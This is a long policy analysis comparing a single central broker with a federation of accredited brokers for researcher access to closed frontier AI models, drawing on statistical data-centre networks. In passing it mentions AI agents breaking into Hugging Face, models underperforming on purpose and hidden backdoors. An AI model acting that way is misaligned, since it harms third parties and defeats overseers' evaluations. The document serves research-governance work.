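# One central access broker or many accredited access providers for frontier AI research

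## How outside researchers get access to frontier models today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical boundary, and the models it covers change as AI improves. In autumn 2026, it includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and its rivals from OpenAI and Google. A few companies, the developers, build these models and keep most of the strongest ones closed. Customers of a closed model send in text and get text back, while the weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) stay on the developer's servers.

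Academics, nonprofit groups and government scientists study frontier models to learn what these models can do and whether their safeguards work. Developers hold much of the evidence these researchers need, so someone has to decide who gets access to it and on what conditions.

### Why the strongest models stay closed

Developers restrict access to model weights partly for commercial reasons, because weights cost a great deal to produce and a thief could run a copy for very little. They also do it for security, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away, and nobody can then take the model back.

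Partial access carries smaller versions of the same risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Log-probabilities, the scores that show how likely a model was to produce each word, let a skilled outsider work out facts about the model's size and design. Testing the safety classifiers (filters that screen prompts and answers) reveals where they fail, and notes on those failures would help an attacker if they leaked. A dishonest tester could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. People who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Every outside project also takes staff time away from other work.

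Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of the risks of giving outsiders access with technical, legal and physical precautions that other industries use routinely. This is plausible, but their argument rests largely on analogy with those industries. They report that no outside evaluator had yet tried the deepest kind of access on a closed model.

### What researchers need beyond the public product

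Public versions of frontier models are hard to study because their developers build them to decline dangerous requests. When a model won't explain how to exploit a software flaw, an outside researcher can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or whether safety training or a filter blocked the answer. Usage limits can also stop researchers from running a test often enough to trust the result. One remedy for the refusals is access to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Another is access to the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem before answering, which can help distinguish a refusal from an inability.

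Other remedies give researchers more than the model's answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, whereas with log-probabilities she can calculate its likelihood directly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the researcher's own examples, brings out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Access to activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it computes an answer, can expose behaviour that question-and-answer testing misses. Charnock and colleagues doubt that documents can replace this access, because a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour, is very hard to find from outside even with the whole training dataset.

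Documents also matter because they cover the training data, the instructions and tools that the deployed model runs with, the developer's internal test results and the design of the safeguards. Sometimes a researcher gets only an assurance. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR could not pursue the matter further.

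Outside testers also get little time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the Code, developers must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code leaves that term vague, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make it more specific.

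| Access level | What the researcher can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it before release, including helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints; read the chain of thought; switch filters off | Topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
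| AL2, "grey-box" | All of AL1, plus fine-tune on custom data, read log-probabilities and filter responses, change how the model picks words | Also the methods behind internal tests and the settings of tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | All of AL2, plus read and change activations, design the fine-tuning objective, inspect the filters directly | Also full internal test reports, a breakdown of the datasets, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the test results |

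They think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers already. The levels are based on public information about the access developers have granted, so actual practice may differ, and the Code can be interpreted in other ways.

A more important limit for researchers in general is that the ladder is for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and ties the depth of access to the model's risk. A scientist who studies the internal workings of models needs activations however risky the model is, so she would start at AL3, where developers have the least experience and the most to lose.

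### The developer as gatekeeper

At present, developers choose which outside researchers get access to their frontier models. One example is Anthropic's arrangement of October 2026, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives selected outsiders deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company.

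Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside organisations, according to Reuters. Organisations in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Organisations in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can insist on redactions, which they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is so far the only organisation in this tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

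Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the last restriction more narrowly, as covering "certain model architecture details". Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in those narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what the company removed. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will describe the scope and limits of its access.

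Anthropic compared this to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But banks do not choose their inspectors, and that difference matters most for access.

These terms followed a dispute over control of publications. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

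The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts and redacted only confidential information.

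The sources are anonymous and the companies contest part of the story, but a contract that Reuters saw is consistent with it. Under that contract, evaluators can be barred from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Contract terms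 cannot remove that pressure while the developer decides whether to invite outsiders again.

Researchers who depend on a company for access do not always soften their criticism of it. In May 2026 METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any outsider. But METR is well known and well funded, having raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. A university group with one grant and one contact at the company is less free to criticize it.

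### Government testers

Governments have their own testers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests frontier models, mainly for national-security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and their safeguards and publishes research on the risks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can require a developer to give access to a model for evaluation.

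These testers can get detailed access. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI and the British institute several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how the classifiers work and where they are weak. But CAISI, the British institute, the AI Office and METR receive access to do their own work, so these arrangements don't give university researchers a way to pursue their own questions.

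METR's arrangement does not solve it either. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to embed several independent organisations with the access of highly privileged employees. The letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, adds that this should complement "additional, broader forms of access for independent researchers".

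### The six jobs of an access broker

Broader access needs somebody to stand between the researcher and the developer. An access broker is an intermediary that decides or arranges who gets access to closed models and on what terms. It has six jobs:

1. Vet the person: check who the applicant is, whether she is competent and what she intends.
2. Vet the project: judge its scientific merit and the harm that it could do.
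3. Provide the secure environment in which the work takes place.
4. Settle terms with the developer, including the depth of access and the right to publish.
5. Monitor use, and check outputs before they leave.
6. Suspend access when something goes wrong, and hear appeals.

A hypothetical request shows what each way of getting access involves. Marta Ruiz, a postdoctoral researcher in Valencia, has built a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model is underperforming on purpose. The probe works on models whose weights anyone can download. She wants to know whether it also works on a closed frontier model, so she asks for eight weeks of access to a helpful-only version, its activations from every layer, and permission to run 2,000 test questions about software vulnerabilities.

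The broker's staff first check Ruiz herself. They confirm her post with the university, read her earlier papers and ask who pays her. They learn that she advised a rival developer until the spring, which raises the concern that know-how could pass between companies, so they have her sign a statement that the work is over and that she will not resume it during the project. If the government limits access by foreigners, they also consider her nationality.

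Specialists then review the proposal. They agree that she needs a frontier model, because she has already done what she can on open ones. They are less convinced that she needs every layer, so they cut the request to six layers. They also remove about 140 questions that ask for working attack code and suggest others that test the same knowledge without producing a weapon.

Bulk activations could help someone reverse-engineer the model, so Ruiz works in a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where everything is checked before it leaves. The weights stay with the developer, she sends her commands through an interface, and her account closes automatically after forty working days. Charnock and colleagues note that existing enclaves need all parties online at once and still struggle with very large computations. The broker must also guard its own offices and staff. METR (2026) sorts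 its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, but it still had two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

When they negotiate terms, the developer asks for the right to approve Ruiz's paper. The broker refuses and proposes a thirty-day review in which the developer may remove only architectural details and Ruiz may say that something is missing. A postdoc negotiating alone would probably have accepted the developer's terms, but a broker can insist on better ones because it brings the developer a steady flow of vetted researchers.

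In the fifth week, Ruiz asks to export a file of raw activations. The checker refuses the request but releases the probe's accuracy scores, which are all she needs for her paper. A few nights later, the logs show several hundred requests for attack code within an hour.

The broker suspends her account that night and informs the developer. Ruiz explains that an old script ran the questions the reviewers had removed. A panel that had no part in the suspension reads the logs, finds that they support her explanation, and restores her access after four days with a warning. The same panel would have heard her complaint if the reviewers had turned her down at the start.

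A developer that grants access directly does most of the six jobs itself, as an interested party. In METR's case, Anthropic chose the organisation, supplied the machines and decided what stays off limits. Moving these jobs to an intermediary would take some of those decisions away from the company. It would leave open whether one body should do the jobs for every researcher in a country, or many bodies should each do them for their own applicants.

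## The two designs defined

In both designs, somebody other than the developer decides which researchers get in. The designs differ in how many bodies can say yes.

A single broker, also called a clearinghouse, makes every access decision for a country, or for several countries that share it. Ruiz, the postdoc from Valencia, would send her request to the broker, and its approval would apply to every developer in the scheme. If it refused, she could appeal but could not try another broker.

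In an accredited federation, a regulator called the accreditor approves several brokers, and each makes its own access decisions under a common standard. The brokers might be universities, research institutes or companies that run secure enclaves. Ruiz could apply to an enclave in Barcelona, or to an institute in Paris that specialises in the inner workings of models. The accreditor inspects both and can remove either from its list, but it never decides on Ruiz's application.

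A single broker with regional offices is still a single broker if one head office can overrule them all. A federation with only one approved broker also works as a single broker. This could happen in a small country if only one of its institutions could afford a secure enclave.

Both definitions assume that the broker's approval binds the developer, which isn't true of every proposal. In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford suggested a review board that would read research proposals and recommend some of them, while the developer kept the right to approve, reject or defer. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) contrasts this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a large online platform can refuse a researcher's data request only on narrow grounds. Without that kind of backing, review boards can only advise, whether there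 is one or many.

A broker without leverage over developers can also pass on only what they choose to give. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a US government programme that distributes computing power and AI credits to researchers, is an example. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, Anthropic's 2024 contribution covered ten researchers with climate-related projects and excluded evaluations of its model Claude.

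| Job | Single broker | Federation: each broker | Federation: the accreditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vet the person | Checks every applicant | Checks its own applicants | Sets the minimum checks and samples past files |
| 2. Vet the project | Reviews every proposal | Reviews the proposals it receives | Defines risk categories, rules on no proposal |
| 3. Provide the secure environment | Runs an enclave, or hires hosts that take no decisions | Runs or rents an enclave | Sets security rules and inspects |
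| 4. Settle terms with the developer | Negotiates one agreement with each developer | Negotiates its own, or uses a model contract | May write the model contract |
| 5. Monitor use and check outputs | Sees all the logs | Sees the logs of its own researchers | Receives incident reports and warns other brokers |
| 6. Suspend access and hear appeals | Suspends researchers; a separate panel hears appeals | Suspends its own researchers and hears their appeals | Suspends or removes brokers; may check that an appeal was fair |

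### Splitting the jobs

The two designs differ in who approves people and projects. Other jobs, such as hosting, can be either central or spread out under both designs. One body may vet researchers while many host them, as with the US federal research data centers, where researchers use confidential statistics at sites around the country. Or universities may approve their own people, who all work through one national enclave. Vetting can also be divided. Ruiz's university knows who she is and whether she is honest, while a central panel of specialists is better placed to judge what harm her 2,000 questions about software vulnerabilities could do in the wrong hands.

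*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a layered scheme of this sort for AI tools in biology, modelled on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. In the first layer, research institutions would vouch for their own users and be accountable for vetting them. A second layer would screen the biological sequences that the tools generate, and a third would monitor users over time for behaviour that doesn't fit their declared research.

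Every split adds a place where a request can get stuck. In *After the Award* (2026), Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, coded the public terms of ten programmes that offer academics AI seats, credits or computing time. Frontier developers ran six, a public agency ran one, and universities or a university consortium ran three. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but the terms of eight or nine of the ten, depending on the coding, didn't show a clear route from the award to the intended research that required no further step by the researcher's institution.

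She also followed her own award. She had a workspace with 25 seats, and university policy required her to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether her use was allowed and got an automatic ticket, but eighteen days later she still had no substantive answer. This is one case, told by the applicant, and her two AI-assisted coding passes agreed poorly on the question of clear routes, so the numbers are uncertain.

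Still, Ruiz's university would have to approve her project even after a single national broker had admitted her. A university that was itself an accredited broker could make both decisions at once. But a university that leaves a professor's request unanswered for 18 days may not be well suited to vetting people who want to read a frontier model's activations.

### A common standard and a single decision-maker

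Developers can use the same access rules without a central body to apply them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for a user's legitimacy and ways to verify users. Any number of developers could adopt it, and each would still decide for itself who gets access.

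Agreeing on the text of a standard is easier than applying it consistently. NTI asks for criteria that are also "consistently applied", but two brokers can apply the same rule differently. If the standard requires "relevant experience", one broker may accept Ruiz's papers on open models while another wants to see a previous project on a closed one. A single decision-maker can also be inconsistent, since an office with no written criteria may reject an application in June that it would have approved in March.

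### Access brokers and assessors

An assessor, such as METR, examines a developer's models or safeguards. It receives access but does not grant it to others. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 concern private assessors, so they would not set up a federation of access brokers.

Assessors and brokers need different skills. Licensing an assessor involves checking that it can judge a model and is independent of the company that made it, while accrediting a broker involves checking that it can judge people, guard an enclave and treat applicants fairly. An excellent testing lab may be bad at all three of the broker's tasks.

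An organisation that both brokers access to models and publishes research on them would have a conflict of interest. Harrington and Vermeulen list government AI safety institutes among the bodies that could run an access programme, because their staff know how to evaluate models and already deal with the developers. But Britain's AI Security Institute also publishes findings on those models, so as a broker it would rule on requests from scientists whose work might contradict those findings.

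*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access by governments, by independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and by cybersecurity researchers and companies that use models for defence. Ruiz doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups because she wants to study how a model works, not certify it or use it to protect a network. Rules written for these groups can easily leave her out.

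### Two kinds of clearinghouse

"Clearinghouse" has recently gained another meaning in American AI policy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) gives the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches.

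The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that it should keep people from wasting resources on the same vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse handles information about bugs and, under the terms of section 2(d), does none of the six jobs of an access broker.

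Section 3(b) deals with access separately. It requires several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency sets with the help of classified tests. A developer could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

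Only the trusted-partner clause resembles access brokering, and only slightly. It gives the government a part in choosing who gets a model early, but it includes no review of research projects, no enclave for visiting scientists, no right to publish and no appeal. A scientist who suspected that a model underperforms on purpose would have no obvious way to get access to it.

In July, CNBC reported that the two functions might merge. Citing one person familiar with the matter, it said that Gold Eagle would also have authority to decide which partners get new models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases. The official said that cooperation is voluntary and that the companies decide the timing and extent of each release, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη»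 της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the story.

The order's wording supports the official, and the CNBC report rests on one anonymous source. But the denial was about releases in general, so it doesn't quite settle who chooses the early partners. The government had also shown that it could restrict access without a licensing law. It had temporarily blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national-security grounds, and OpenAI had limited new models to trusted partners after government requests. By early September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a programme that companies were eager to join but outsiders did not understand.

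If CNBC was right, the United States was building something close to a single broker, though it would serve companies that want to use models rather than researchers who want to study them. That prospect worried Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared "potential weaponization" of the partner clause against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

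### Delegated access since 2018

The proposals for researchers have a longer history. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) discussed an arrangement called "central access licensing", in which the provider of an AI capability, rather than a separate broker, controls access to it. Users would reach the capability remotely, for instance through linked secure data centres, and would accept terms and conditions, while the provider kept the code. The provider could limit the speed of use to make large-scale abuse harder, and could take legal action against people who broke the terms. Companies now sell closed models in roughly this way.

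Brundage and colleagues, who included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, warned that this arrangement could make misuse by AI organisations or by insiders more likely by concentrating AI services in a few organisations. Some participants in the workshop behind their work thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

Their related idea of a "sharing regime" is closer to a federation. Developers would share the most hazardous capabilities only with organisations or individuals who met certain criteria, such as having established security routines, or who agreed to random inspection by other members or an outside agency. The outside agency is an early version of the accreditor. Members, though, would get the capability for their own use and would not admit anyone else.

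In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) focused on researchers rather than users in general. They found that lack of access often limits research and that the access researchers need varies greatly by field. They recommended a special interface for research, with independent review of who could use it.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest version of delegation in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and not to shut down their accounts. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They also reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programme, though they acknowledged that their evidence came from informal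 talks with colleagues and was skewed.

The second promise requires somebody to tell good-faith researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues would give this task to trusted universities, government bodies or civil society organisations, which would review researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own keys to the developer's interface, authorise its own network of researchers, and answer for any misuse the developer traced to those keys. NAIRR would help assemble the first partners, including academic organisations abroad and nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

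This is most of an accredited federation, with several brokers that each decide and bear the consequences, but it has no accreditor. Developers would not have to give up control entirely, and Longpre and colleagues warned that the scheme would be severely limited if companies picked only a few partners or left out the more critical ones. It also leaves open where the deeper work would happen. A key is enough to send a model questions, but Ruiz needs activations, and a broker needs an enclave to provide them.

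As a precedent, they cited research on Meta's social media data in which the University of Michigan was the trusted intermediary. The example is evidence that a company will let an outsider stand between it and researchers. But it involves only one university and one company, so it is weak evidence about whether a dozen such intermediaries would behave alike.

Harrington and Vermeulen, writing for the Mozilla Foundation a few months later, discussed both designs. Their independent mechanism could select and vet researchers, grant subsidised access and authorise deeper access to models and documents. It could sit in NAIRR, a government AI safety institute or an industry-funded body, and they also mentioned Longpre and colleagues' network of organisations. They recommended a public consultation on the institutional design.

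They did warn against relying on one organisation to do all the outside research, because of bottlenecks and the need for varied expertise. An organisation that instead admits thousands of researchers from different fields would draw on varied expertise, though it could still become a bottleneck.

### The nearest comparisons

No published work seems to have directly compared the two designs for research on AI models. There also seems to be no proposal from 2025 or 2026 for a dedicated researcher-access clearinghouse, or for an accredited access network, that covers frontier models in general. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the risks of giving evaluation companies and independent researchers access to closed models, and ways to reduce those risks. The closest comparisons concern other kinds of access.

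*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical alliance of countries that trains a frontier model together. The alliance could offer access to users in all its countries through one central interface, or it could send the model to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt it and offer access locally. Local copies might run faster and more efficiently. But this choice is about how to serve ordinary users, and the second option gives the weights to more organisations, which a federation of access brokers need not do.

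*From Pilots to Production* (2026) is more relevant to the argument about vetting. It concerns federated training, in which several institutions train one model without pooling their data, so each must decide whether to run code that others wrote. Having every site review the code duplicates work and produces inconsistent verdicts, while a single central reviewer makes every site wait for its review and depend on its judgement. The paper proposes that reviewers sign the code they have checked. A hub then distributes the code with the signatures, and each site decides which reviewers to trust.

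Brokers could certify researchers in much the same way, but people are harder to certify than code. A signed file stays the same, while a researcher can change employer, run out of money or come under someone's influence a month after the check.

### The case for each design

The case for a single broker rests on five premises.

1. People who can judge both a researcher and the danger of a project on a frontier model are scarce, so several brokers could not all be good at it. Harrington and Vermeulen assume such a shortage when they suggest placing an access programme inside existing specialised bodies.
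2. Where several brokers decide separately, a dishonest applicant can try one after another until one says yes. This is applicant shopping, and it makes wrong approvals more likely with every broker added.
3. One body treats similar applications more alike than several bodies do, even when the several follow the same standard.
4. An enclave, a monitoring team and a contract with each developer cost nearly as much for ten researchers as for a hundred. One large broker is therefore cheaper per project.
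5. A body that sees all the logs can connect events that look harmless apart, such as two researchers at different universities who each ask for half of an attack.

The case for an accredited federation rests on six.

6. A single broker's wrong refusal can end a good project, whereas a second broker may put it right.
7. Brokers close to an applicant know things that a distant office doesn't, and some of these things matter. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, organised by the vaccine coalition CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office, participants stressed that judgements about trusted users should depend on context.
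8. Research fields need such different kinds of access that specialised brokers judge requests better than a general one.
9. A single broker is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. A backlog, a break-in or a budget cut there would hold up research everywhere.
10. Whoever controls the only broker can decide which questions go unasked. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* calls for research capacity outside industry that also covers privacy and the integrity of information. A broker that answers to security agencies might not think those worth its time.
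11. The accreditor can spot a careless broker and remove it before it does serious harm. If it can't, the federation is only as safe as its weakest member.

Premises 2 and 6 rely on the same mechanism. A second broker gives another chance to everyone the first one refused, honest or not, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how many applicants are dishonest, how often brokers err and which kind of error does more harm. Premises 3 and 7 are also in tension, because judgements that take context into account will look inconsistent to someone comparing only the paperwork.

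Premise 11 omits the corresponding risk for a single broker, which can also be careless and has no accreditor above it unless the law provides one.

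## Research data centre networks in the United States, Britain and Germany

Statistical agencies have dealt with a similar access problem for decades. They hold microdata, the individual records of people, households and firms behind the published totals. Economists and health researchers want these records because a national average can't show whether the same families stay poor from one decade to the next. But publishing the records would break the agencies' promise of confidentiality, since anyone could search the files for a neighbour or a competitor.

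Many countries have research data centres, supervised facilities where approved researchers can use records without taking them away. Someone must vet the researchers, approve their projects, run the facilities and check results before release. The United States, Britain and Germany give these jobs to different bodies, so their networks show how a single broker and a federation of accredited providers work in practice.

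### The United States: many rooms, one set of servers

The Census Bureau runs the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers with partner institutions, many of them universities. In 2015 the network had 20 sites, where about 700 researchers worked on more than 200 projects (Census Bureau 2015). By February 2026 it had 37 sites (Census Bureau, *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*). Seven federal partner agencies supply data directly through the centres (Census Bureau, *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*).

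The terminals in the rooms have no hard drives and connect to the Census Bureau's own servers, where all the confidential files stay and all the computing happens (*The Researcher Handbook*, Census Bureau, 2026). Researchers can't go online or bring in laptops or memory sticks. The 37 sites therefore all give access to one secure enclave, and a new site adds seats without adding another copy of the data to guard.

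The Census Bureau requires every researcher to hold Special Sworn Status, which puts them under the same penalties as the Bureau's employees. Disclosing confidential information carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Researchers must pass a background investigation, renew their status and repeat the data security training every year, and keep the information secret for life. They must also have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years, so Marta Ruiz could not get access from Valencia.

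The status covers one approved project and the data named in the proposal. A researcher who has a new idea halfway through must ask whether it fits the approved project. If it doesn't, she needs either a new proposal or an "expansion of scope", which the Bureau seldom grants and never more than twice per project. The Bureau will not release results that fall outside what it approved.

Researchers who want approval to use the Bureau's own data must show that their project will benefit the Bureau's programmes. The Bureau tells them that it swears researchers in "to further its agenda" and that nobody has a right to sworn status. They must deliver a technical report on the benefits and at least one working paper, and the Bureau withholds their final results until they have certified what the project achieved.

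The law that protects the Census Bureau's data requires research using the data to help the Bureau improve it. This requirement is broader than it sounds, because a researcher who finds an error in a survey has helped the Bureau improve it. Still, an excellent project that does nothing for the Bureau's data does not qualify for access. The Bureau is the only body that can grant access, and it also decides which research questions are worth pursuing.

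Everything researchers take out of the room, including handwritten notes, must be checked first. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the researcher prepares a request, the administrator of her site reviews it, and a disclosure officer then approves it or takes it to a review board. The Bureau tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for ordinary results. Researchers who need only the direction and statistical significance of their findings, for a conference talk for example, can use a quicker route. Some other agencies with data in the centres, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, have their own rules for releasing results.

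Central checking has an advantage here that separate checkers would find hard to match. Two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a single firm's figures when someone subtracts one from the other. The Bureau therefore keeps a running total of each project's output, so researchers can't avoid the review board by splitting a large request into several small ones. This supports the argument that a body that sees everything can connect events that look innocent separately, at least within one project.

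The partner institutions make few decisions, but some of these affect who can afford to do research. Fees differ between sites, and the Bureau warns researchers who change universities not to expect access at the same cost. A researcher who wants to add a second site to her project needs the consent of that site's executive director. A few projects qualify for remote access, which makes location matter less. Otherwise, researchers at universities without a centre nearby must meet the same standard as everyone else but pay more, at least for travel.

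### Sixteen agencies and one application form

Until recently, researchers who wanted records from several federal agencies had to fill in a different form for each one, under different rules. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 required the statistical agencies to adopt a common process with a single application form, standard review criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The website for this Standard Application Process opened in December 2022 and covers sixteen agencies and units, including the Census Bureau. At the end of 2025 its catalogue listed 1,564 confidential datasets, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process.

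The website passes each application to the agency that owns the data, where reviewers judge it under the shared criteria. If the Bureau of Justice Statistics refuses, the applicant can appeal but can't take the same request to another agency, because no other agency can grant access to those files.

Researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025, which brought the total since the launch to 1,191. The reviews took longer when more people had to agree:

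| Type of application | Limit | Average in 2025 | Average since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 days | 53 days | 75 days |
| Several agencies or approvers within the process | 168 days | 129 days | 115 days |
| Approval also needed from outside, such as a state government | None | Not published | 196 days |

Reviews by a single agency have become faster, while joint reviews have become slower. Few researchers seem to apply for data from more than one agency, with only 17 applications in three years going to two or more data-owning agencies. NCSES acknowledges that the system can't yet support some projects that would link data from several agencies.

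The averages also hide what happened to part of the system in 2025. Four agencies stopped reviewing applications, put off their application window or withdrew datasets:

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to everything except six datasets from its long-running surveys of young people. Those six attract about 80 per cent of its applications. It cancelled pending and ongoing projects on nearly all the others, citing a shortage of resources.
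- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March, for lack of staff, though it went on checking the results of some existing projects.
- The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality, which runs the national survey on drug use, paused in June for the same reason. It cleared its backlog and planned to reopen in January 2026.
- The tax authority's Statistics of Income Division did not open its yearly window. A freeze on personnel work had already kept it from bringing in the researchers whose projects it approved in 2024.

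The tax researchers had approval but still couldn't start. Their delay wouldn't show up in any table of review times, because their reviews were over. An unread application has no final review time, so it probably doesn't count towards the average until someone finishes reviewing it.

The education centre and the tax division were still turning away new applicants in June 2026, according to a notice in NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026). The wider cause was lost capacity across the federal statistical system. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the agencies had substantially fewer staff than in early 2025 and gaps in their leadership, though several had begun to hire again.

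The White House budget office (OMB) oversees the process. Under its policy, it "shall work with" an agency that fails to comply, which in 2025 meant a public notice, emails to researchers and regular updates from the agencies. NCSES describes no penalty for missing a deadline. A common form made the system easier to use, but an agency without reviewers still could not review applications, and none of the fifteen other agencies in the scheme could decide on its behalf.

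Some of the agencies want to pool more of the work, mainly because they are short of money and people. In late 2025, staff from thirteen of them discussed a central service that would review applications, check researchers' credentials, manage projects and clear results. A working group is turning the discussion into recommendations. If the agencies handed over the reviewing of applications, the United States would move a long way towards a single broker for federal data. That service would need protection against the staff cuts that stopped the four agencies.

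### Britain: one accreditor for people, projects and places

British law gives more of the decisions to a single body. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified records for research in the public interest. This power does not cover health and adult social care records. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, accredits the researchers, their projects and the secure enclaves ("processing environments") where they work. A Research Accreditation Panel, which the Authority set up in 2020, supervises all three kinds of accreditation.

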